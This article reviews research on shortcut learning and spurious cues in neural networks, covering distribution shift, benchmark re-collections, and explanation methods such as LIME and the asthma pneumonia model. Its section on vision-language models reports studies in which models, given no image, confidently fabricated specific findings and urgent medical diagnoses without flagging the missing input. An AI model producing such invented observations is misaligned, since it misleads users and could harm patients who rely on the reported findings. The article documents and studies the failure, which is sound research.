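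Slow training seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the two-feature example, the minority errors disappear after a few hundred steps, and image networks usually train for many thousands. The ResNet50 trained on Waterbirds classified even its minority training images correctly, but it often misclassified new minority images.

### Memorising the exceptions

A linear classifier with two weights cannot memorise its training examples, but adding a private feature for each example makes this possible. Suppose there are 100 training examples, 95 from the majority and 5 from the minority. Each private feature equals 5 for its own example and 0 for every other, including all future ones. These features represent the accidental details, such as an oddly shaped cloud, by which a large network can recognise one particular picture.

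The maximum-margin solution now has w₁ = 0.442 and w₂ = 0.099, with further weights on the private features. For a new minority example, the intended feature contributes 0.442 towards the right answer and the cue contributes 0.497 towards the wrong one, so the classifier gets it wrong. It classifies the five minority training examples correctly only because of their private features. Longer training would not help, because training approaches this same solution. With 950 majority and 50 minority examples, however, w₁ rises to 0.884 and w₂ falls to 0.021, and the classifier gets new minority examples right. Relying on the cue would now require private weights for ten times as many exceptions, so relying on the intended feature gives a smaller overall weight norm.

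Nagarajan and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, *geometric skew*, in real image data. They found that a classifier needs larger weights to separate more images by the intended features, perhaps because a larger set contains more unusual images. Separating only the few minority images therefore takes much smaller weights than separating the whole set.

Suppose the intended features need weights of length 10 to classify the whole set with the required margin, but only length 1 to classify the minority, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose also that the minority weights put no majority image on the wrong side, and that the cue takes the values ±1. A weight of 1 on the cue then classifies the majority with the required margin. It also pushes every minority image 1 unit the wrong way, so the intended features must supply 2 units for those images, which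 takes weights of length 2. The total length is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, compared with 10 without the cue, so the maximum-margin solution uses the cue. When Nagarajan and colleagues added a cue to handwritten digits and reversed it in the test, the accuracy of a maximum-margin classifier fell steadily as the correlation between cue and label in training grew stronger.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains the choice by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In the set of 1,000 cows and camels, the ground rule is wrong on 20 training images and the animal rule on 50. A network that can memorise its mistakes reaches perfect training accuracy with either rule, but it has fewer images to memorise with the ground rule. This explanation requires the intended feature to be noisier than the cue.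 In simulations, larger models did worse on the minority only if the majority was large enough and the cue was informative enough compared with the intended features. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, the harm from model size disappeared.

They also varied the size of networks that classified hair in celebrity photographs as blond or not. Gender was the unintended cue, and blond men were the smallest group. They trained all these networks with extra weight on the minority groups. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while large networks with no training errors exceeded 60%, despite a lower average error. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high at every size. Model size therefore affected whether the weighting worked, but a smaller network would not have avoided the problem in ordinary training.

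Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcuts to the preference for a maximum margin. In their linear task, the intended feature predicted the label perfectly, yet the trained model used the cue for the majority of examples and overfitted the rest. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so training had not stopped too early. In the two-feature example, by contrast, the maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. Both results can be true because the maximum-margin solution is safe only when there is nothing to memorise, and the private features in the linear task let the model memorise individual examples. Large image networks have plenty of room to memorise, so Puli and colleagues' account seems more relevant to them.

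### Simple features and available features

Unlike the models in the linear examples, deep networks build their own features from the pixels, and some features are easier to build than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how much this matters with artificial datasets that contained one simple feature and several complex ones. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In one dataset, a single cut separated the classes along the simple feature, while the classes alternated across five bands along each complex feature.

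When the researchers shuffled the simple feature after training, the AUC fell to 0.5, no better than guessing, but it stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex features. The networks had relied on the simple feature alone, although the complex ones were also available to learn. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and increasing the number of complex features did not change it.

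Artificial data make this result clear but also limit it, because in a natural photograph it's often unclear whether grass is simpler than a cow. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because nobody had a general and rigorous definition of a feature. They provide such a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

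Theory supports the idea that a simple cue can delay the learning of a complex intended feature. In the XOR problem, the label depends on whether two features have the same sign, so neither feature alone predicts it. A small network can normally learn this from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of input dimensions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this number is no longer enough if the data also contain a cue that predicts the label linearly.

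A preference for simple rules is also a common explanation of why large networks generalise at all. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that this preference can do harm even when the groups are equally large and there is no obvious shortcut, just because one group is harder for the model to learn than another.

The best-known evidence from natural images concerns texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, and cat was not among its top three guesses. Across all such images, networks trained on ImageNet strongly favoured texture, while people went by shape. The same type of network learned to use shape when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of the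 photographs in an altered style, so its design didn't force it to use texture. Texture is a borderline case of an unintended cue, because real elephants do have elephant skin. A network that relies on it will only fail on images where skin and shape disagree or where the texture is hard to see.

Hermann and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that these experiments tend to mix. *Predictivity* is how well a feature predicts the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. They varied each property independently in generated data and found that networks can rely on a more available feature even when another is more predictive. The two-feature example shows the same pattern. The intended feature is right 100% of the time and the cue 95%, but the cue is five times as large and dominates the first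 step. The researchers also found that, on natural images, standard networks relied on features outside the object more than the statistics of the data justified.

Hermann and colleagues predict that this bias is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, but does not arise in a linear network. Yet Nagarajan and colleagues and Puli and colleagues both show that linear classifiers can rely on an unintended cue. The results may differ because the studies examined different conditions. A linear model can favour the cue early in training, or when it can memorise exceptions, without having the kind of bias that Hermann and colleagues define.

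The accounts also differ on whether the cue has to be simpler than the intended feature. Shah and colleagues explain shortcuts by simplicity, but Nagarajan and colleagues chose tasks in which a straight boundary was enough for the intended feature and the cue was sometimes wrong. Their classifiers used the cue anyway, so a cue does not have to be simpler to be used. D'Amour and colleagues also found that changing the random seed can change which shortcut a model uses, though the seed should make little difference if networks always used the simplest feature. Perhaps real data contain several similarly simple features, and chance determines which one a model uses. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

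### Where the cue enters the network

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) asked which layers are responsible for a network's reliance on an unintended cue. They used three image datasets with known cues: CIFAR-10 with a handwritten digit in the corner that matched the class, Waterbirds with the background as the cue, and celebrity photographs with gender as a cue for hair colour. They divided each of four types of network into six blocks of layers, from input to output.

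The researchers trained some blocks on skewed data, where the cue nearly always matched the label, and others on clean data, where it was uninformative. They then tested the combined network on clean images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a clearly visible digit, training everything on clean data gave an error of 4.3% and training everything on skewed data gave 25.3%. Two kinds of combination show how the blocks contribute to the 21-point difference:

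- **Clean early blocks, skewed later blocks.** If the error falls well below 25.3%, the early blocks of the fully skewed network must have been supplying the cue. Tsoy and Konstantinov call this contribution *encoding*.
- **Skewed early blocks, clean later blocks.** If the error stays well above 4.3%, the early blocks must have lost some of the intended features. They call this *forgetting*.

No single block accounted for the whole effect. The researchers conclude in summary that shallow layers mostly encode the cue and deep layers mostly forget the intended features, but where the encoding happened varied a good deal. The first block contributed little in the main experiments. For the digit in the corner, most of the encoding happened in the second and third blocks of one network and in the fourth block of two others. For gender, around 60% happened in the fifth block, next to last. This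 makes some sense, because a network needs more processing to recognise a person's gender than a mark in a fixed place.

The forgetting was more consistent, with the last layer accounting for 67% to 88% of it across all the networks and datasets with the stronger correlation. So most of the extra error disappeared when the earlier blocks came from skewed training and only the last layer was trained on clean data. The earlier blocks must therefore have kept much of the information about the intended features, but the last layer did not use it. These networks had already trained on ImageNet, which probably gave them useful features before they were trained on data containing the cue. A network trained only on skewed data might have less to recover.

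### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Networks may also use features that people cannot see, unlike the grass, the digit and the elephant skin. An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that these errors come from *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. They report that such features are widespread in standard datasets. Many researchers had regarded the errors as a flaw in the networks.

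These features complicate the idea of an unintended cue because they can also predict the labels of new natural images, so they may keep working once the network is in use. Training does not discourage a network from using them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses their predictive value and concludes that they are more than noise or quirks of one training set.

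People may be able to perceive some of the non-robust features that mislead networks, although Ilyas and colleagues call such features incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. They chose correctly well above chance for most of the images, though guessing a label from a few options is much easier than describing the pattern behind it.

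This limits what an explanation of a network's decision can achieve. A method could correctly mark the pixels that the network used, and a doctor might still see only ordinary lung tissue there. The doctor could then easily conclude that the network had relied on signs of disease, when it had used a faint pattern in the same place.

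## How much accuracy is lost when the data change?

Studies of single classifiers show that accuracy can fall sharply when a cue no longer predicts the label. Larger studies have measured the loss across hundreds of networks, but most report only the total loss. Accuracy can drop because the cue agrees with the label less often or because the images are harder to classify. Suppose a network is right on 98% of the examples where an unintended cue agrees with the label and on 60% of the others. If the cue agrees in 95% of the test data, overall accuracy is 96.1%. If it agrees in only half of the new data, accuracy falls to 79.0%, even though the images are no harder. Fog that lowered accuracy by 17.1 points in both groups would also bring the total down to 79.0%, even if the cue still agreed with the label in 95% of the images.

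Let a be a model's accuracy on examples where the cue agrees with the label, and b its accuracy on the rest. If the share of examples where they agree falls from p to q, the less reliable cue lowers overall accuracy by (p − q)(a − b). Any further loss means that a or b has also fallen, usually because the inputs are harder or less familiar. The best-known studies didn't measure a and b, so we need other evidence to separate the two causes.

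### New photographs for an old test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure that produced ImageNet's test photographs. They took candidates from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those showing a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its *selection frequency*. The researchers chose ten new images per class, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

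Every network did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for only about one point either way. On a similar re-collection of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Accuracy on the new images was roughly 1.11 times accuracy on the old test set, minus 20.2 points, so each point gained on the old set corresponded to a gain of slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against repeated use of the old test set as the cause of the drop, because in that case the newer networks should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

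The difficulty of the images explains much more of the lost accuracy. Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool, using images that more of the workers had picked. All three sets had correct labels.

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

The 73% set was meant to match ImageNet, whose images had an average frequency of 71%, but *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it didn't. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so chance affected its measured frequency. ImageNet's photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates had not. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 75% was therefore more likely to have been scored too high by chance, and an ImageNet image with the same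 score too low, so the new set still had worse images after the scores were matched.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge whether each image matched its label. On average, 85.2% said yes for ImageNet images and 80.7% for images in the new set. After the researchers corrected for this difference, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder photographs, although the re-collection is often cited as proof that classifiers are brittle. It is also weak evidence about unintended cues, because a faithful copy of the procedure would tend to reproduce them.

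### Household objects in unusual positions

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built ObjectNet to break such correlations. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app told each worker which object to use and randomly chose one of four kinds of room, a rotation for the object and one of three camera angles, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

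On those 113 classes, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. Seven human annotators did much better, scoring about 95% in a preliminary test.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the random rooms, rotations and angles. For a ResNet-152, they report a gap of about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between angles. However, they ranked the conditions separately within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if the room makes no difference. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or roughly 40 per room. At this network's accuracy of 29%, chance alone would put the best of four rooms about 13 to 15 points above the worst. The 15-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the networks relied on the background.

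Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, also objected that ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects in a cluttered scene, while ImageNet's usually show one object close up. When he cropped ObjectNet's photographs to the labelled object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in his own runs, and by 10 to 15 compared with the figures that Barbu and colleagues had published. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Overall accuracy was still far below that on ImageNet. Cropping removes the background, but also removes competing objects and makes the target larger, so this result can't isolate the effect of background cues either.

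A retraining experiment suggests that unfamiliar inputs are the main cause of the drop in accuracy. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet-152 on 64 ObjectNet images per class, and accuracy rose only from 29% to 50%. When Tsoy and Konstantinov experimented with known cues, training a last layer on clean data removed most of the extra error, because the earlier layers had kept the intended features. The ResNet-152 may instead have lacked good features for unfamiliar views, such as a chair on its back.

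### Accuracy on a line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark built from changes that occur in practice, unlike random rotations and re-collected photographs, which are experiments. In its wildlife dataset, the test photographs come from automatic cameras that supplied no training images. In its satellite dataset, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018, and each network is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. In a third dataset, Camelyon17, the network must decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training patches.

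Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on these and other datasets and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on an i.i.d. test. For many kinds of change, the points lay almost exactly on one line. The line accounted for 98.4% of the variation on the satellite images and 99.6% on the re-collected ImageNet. Longer training, more training data of the same kind, or different settings moved a model along the line but rarely off it.

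The line is straight only on a *probit* scale, which converts each accuracy into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. In it, the chance that a classifier labels an image correctly depends on the difference between the classifier's skill and the image's difficulty. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and the new images are harder by a fixed amount, all classifiers move down by the same distance on the probit scale. For example, a shift of half a unit takes one classifier from 95% to 87% and a weaker one from 80% to 63%. The model therefore reproduces, without including any cues, the smaller loss for better classifiers seen on the re-collected ImageNet.

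A straight line doesn't rule out unintended cues, though, because classifiers that all relied on the same cue to a similar degree could also lose accuracy together. The line does show that a better i.i.d. score often goes with better performance on other data, which is a real argument for ordinary testing.

Camelyon17 was the clearest exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on the i.i.d. test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. The hospitals stain and scan their tissue differently. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the spread but didn't remove it. The spread looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. It is still unclear whether the models that failed relied on a cue or performed poorly just because the colours were unfamiliar.

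The line can even slope downwards. In the cows and camels example, it would do so between the ground rule and the animal rule if all four groups became equally common. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features. They prove a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers, and find that shortcut features can help create the conditions for it.

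### Do larger models and broader data help?

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to lose less accuracy than networks trained on ImageNet when the data changed. It learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web, and it can sort pictures into classes named in words without training on labelled examples of them. Alec Radford and colleagues reported that their best CLIP model matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at about 76%. On ObjectNet it reached about 72%, compared with 33% for the ResNet-101. Image classifiers in general therefore need not lose as much accuracy on ObjectNet as networks trained on ImageNet do.

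In 2024, Qizhou Wang and colleagues questioned whether this robustness extended to cues in the kind of data CLIP is trained on. For their CounterAnimal test, they sorted animal photographs by background and kept, for each species, two backgrounds on which a CLIP model's accuracy differed sharply, such as snow and grass for polar bears. Accuracy dropped between the two backgrounds in CLIP models with different designs and training data, but much less in networks trained on ImageNet. The drop was smaller in larger CLIP models and in those trained on better-filtered data. The researchers also argue on theoretical grounds that CLIP's way of matching images with captions offers no extra protection against such cues.

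The CounterAnimal comparison favours ImageNet networks over CLIP, because Wang and colleagues selected the backgrounds according to where a CLIP model failed. They make a similar complaint about earlier tests, many of which were built around the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. ObjectNet is less open to this complaint, because an app set its conditions at random. CLIP's gain on ObjectNet seems genuine, and it is compatible with the CounterAnimal result. A web-sized collection includes many chairs photographed from odd angles, so fewer inputs are unfamiliar. But most of its polar bears are on snow, and adding more such pictures doesn't weaken the correlation between the two.

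In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) found this problem in detectors of computer-generated speech. Their detectors were built on XLS-R-300M, a large speech model pretrained on unlabelled recordings. In a standard training set from 2019, real and fake recordings differ in how much silence surrounds the speech. Adding training data from a newer collection increased the difference because the new data had the same bias.

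To separate the effect of a broken cue from that of harder inputs, Rubio and colleagues left the speech unchanged and added four seconds of silence or faint noise before or after it. For one detector, every version of this change raised a standard error measure more than 40-fold, from a very low 0.004. Loud background noise, which makes the speech itself harder to analyse, raised it about sixfold. The first increase may be misleadingly large, because the detectors take in only about four seconds of audio and silence at the start could push the speech out. But silence at the end also raised the error greatly.

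Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 that unintended cues are also widespread in image models trained without labels, including models that learn general-purpose features and models that detect anomalies. In medical and industrial examples, classifiers built on these features lost considerable accuracy after plausible changes in the data or its processing. This matters for *foundation models*, large models that developers train once and adapt to many tasks, because every classifier built on the same features can inherit the same cue.

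### Correct answers without an image

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question, and the question can contain cues. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University preprint, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the picture is missing. The study covered 12 models and had not yet been peer-reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

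The researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from chest X-rays and microscope slides to birds, paintings and number plates, but attached no images. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer was a *mirage*, meaning that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most did so 90% to 100% of the time when the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence.

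The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked about the same missing tissue slide. In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. The prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. Diseases were far more common in the answers than normal findings, and many of those diseases, such as heart attack and melanoma, would call for urgent action.

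These rates come from the programming interfaces that developers use. In the ordinary chat products, the models detected the missing image more often, unless the prompt mentioned an attachment. A failed image upload in a hospital's software could create much the same situation.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The figures below cover three of the models and three of the benchmarks. They combine the published scores with the number of questions each model got right without images.

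| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% |
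| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% |

The preprint states that accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them in every case, but this isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks in the table, where images added about 37 and 40 points. The 70% to 80% figure also includes lucky guesses. Random guessing scores about 20% on questions with five options and 50% on yes/no questions, so a model with 75% accuracy on yes/no questions could get two thirds of its score by guessing. Still, most results without images are more than 20 points above guessing, which is a serious flaw in a test of visual understanding.

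The strongest evidence against an image benchmark comes from a model that cannot process images. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the vision-language models they compared it with, and it outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording and structure of the questions reveal many of the answers. It doesn't measure medical skill, because the radiologists had no comparable chance to study the patterns in the questions. The held-out questions share those patterns, so a model can use the same shortcut to score well on the i.i.d. test.

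Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse under that instruction than when the researchers silently left the image out, so this check probably misses some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which runs all the competing models without images and removes every question that at least one of them gets right. This removed about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. Lucky guesses account for part of that, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove about half of the questions. The remaining set is useful for comparing those particular models, but its scores are not absolute measures, as the researchers point out. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below random guessing.

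The gains in the table, from 17 to 40 points, suggest that the models use an image when they have one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of mirages in the internal values of two openly available models while an image was present. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. With matched pairs of questions, a linear classifier could tell mirage-like responses from the others in 57% to 81% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy depended on the model, the benchmark and the part of the network it read.

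Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize from differences between benchmarks that there are two mechanisms. A model may answer from patterns in the text, or it may form an internal representation of an image that doesn't exist. Rewriting the questions would help only with the first. Their label is not fully reliable, because a model that uses the image may still reach the answer that the text suggested.

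### When the cue remains valid

The formula for the accuracy lost when a cue breaks also provides the best argument for leaving some cues alone. If a cue agrees with the label as often in use as in training, then p equals q and no accuracy is lost, however much the network relies on the cue. For example, when a camera photographs the same waterhole for years, it may be reasonable for a classifier to use the background.

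The same applies to some of the answers that models give without seeing the images. Many medical benchmark questions describe the patient's history, and a doctor would also use that history to judge which disease is likely. A model that does so has learned something useful about medicine, even if the benchmark was supposed to measure something else. The problem is that a user may read the score as evidence that the model can interpret a scan.

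Even while a cue stays valid, error rates are far higher for the minority groups, and relying on the cue requires knowing that it will last. In ASVspoof 5, a newer speech benchmark, the organisers trimmed the silence from the test recordings, which removed most of the difference in silence between real and fake ones. Anyone trying to pass off a fake recording can do the same.

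## Why were explanations proposed for classifiers in high-stakes use?

Nobody can judge whether a cue will last without first knowing that the classifier relies on it. Many researchers therefore proposed showing people the reasons for a classifier's decisions. Their argument has four premises:

1. In fields such as medicine, a wrong answer can do serious harm.
2. Accuracy on an i.i.d. test cannot tell a shortcut from the intended rule.
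3. Engineers often have no labelled data from the place of use beforehand.
4. A person who could see the reason for a decision would recognise a bad one.

If all four premises hold, people should look at a classifier's reasons before they rely on it. Few would dispute the first, and the second follows from how a random split works. The third depends on the case. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that medical data are often scarce and expensive, and that equipment and protocols vary. Even the external test in the pneumonia study had very few positive images. But a hospital that can label enough of its own images can test the classifier on them instead.

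The fourth premise is an empirical claim about explanation methods and people, and it still needs testing. The method has to show what the classifier really used, and the person has to notice it and see that it is a bad reason. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, were optimistic because people usually have some knowledge of the subject to compare with the classifier's reasons. They mention a dataset in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the label. An engineer could easily miss this in the raw data but would spot it in a list of reasons. This is an easy case because nobody thinks an identification number causes disease. A pathologist who learned that a model had used microsatellite instability to predict a BRAF mutation would find it much harder to say whether the reason was bad.

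### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which several institutions compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. A third method learned readable if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

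The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population. A doctor who followed the rule and sent them home would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

Suppose that 8% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 8% is right about the recorded patients, but if doctors used it to send 100 asthmatics home, 12 more would die. Testing the model at another hospital would not expose the problem if that hospital also gave asthmatics intensive care. Asthma is therefore a better argument for looking at a model's reasons than the cow on grass, because photographs of cows on sand would expose the image classifier's errors.

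The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk. They could have dealt with this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned, which might include a similar rule about pregnant women. So they kept the networks out of the planned clinical trial and went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

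Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. They used a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, which has the form

g(p) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to another scale, usually the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. The model had 46 curves and 10 pairs, and a doctor could look at all of them. The age curve, for example, rose from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for patients 85 and over. On the log-odds scale, that difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8 if the other features stay the same.

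The model's AUC on 4,352 test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model lost little or no accuracy compared with them. It again associated asthma with a lower risk, but an expert could delete or redraw that term. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

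*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a 2017 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that the old neural networks had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. Keeping the networks out of the trial therefore looks sensible in hindsight, although nobody seems to have checked what the networks had learned.

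To recognise the asthma curve as a mistake, a person has to know both how hospitals treat asthmatics and what the prediction is for. In slides for the talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without it.

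This discovery came from reading the model's curves, without any post-hoc explanation. The curves are the model itself, so they cannot misrepresent it. The asthma case is therefore evidence for using models that people can read. It supports post-hoc explanation only if a separate method can show the same thing about a black box.

### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the fourth premise on people. Their explanation method, LIME, marks the parts of an image or the words of a text that most affect a classifier's output for inputs similar to the one being explained. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies, choosing the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

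The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

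| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably did help, but the experiment had no control group. Some students might have thought of the snow just because they saw the photographs and answered the same question twice. The two errors were also a strong hint, because both were minority examples. In the set of 1,000 cows and camels, 2% of the photographs are minority examples, so a random sample of ten would include at least one only about 18% of the time. And because the classifier was deliberately bad, the experiment can't show whether explanations would also make people distrust a good one.

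Another experiment in the same work involved a flaw that the researchers had not planted. They trained a text classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in an old collection of newsgroup posts. It reached 94.0% accuracy on its test set, but the explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

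Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second version after removing many such words by hand. It did worse on the original test, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. They then recruited people online who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, and showed them explanations from both versions for a few messages. These people were good at picking the version that would do better in the real world, whereas anyone who went by the test score would have picked the other one.

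This is better evidence for the fourth premise than the wolf example, since the cue entered the data by accident during collection. But the participants could compare two classifiers, one of them already cleaned, which an engineer with a single classifier cannot do. The cue was also easy to judge, because "Posting" obviously has nothing to do with religion.

### A tag on photographs of horses

The horse example came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues compared two classifiers that both did very well on the dataset's test. They drew heat maps of the decisions using layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's output among the pixels of the image. For certain horse photographs, one classifier's map was brightest in the lower left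 corner, where a tag named the source of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed the tags before, probably because people rarely look through a whole dataset.

The researchers didn't rely on the heat map alone. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier became much less confident that they showed horses. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". These changes are stronger evidence than the map, because they alter the suspected cue and leave the rest of the picture alone. (The horse result itself came under challenge in 2026.)

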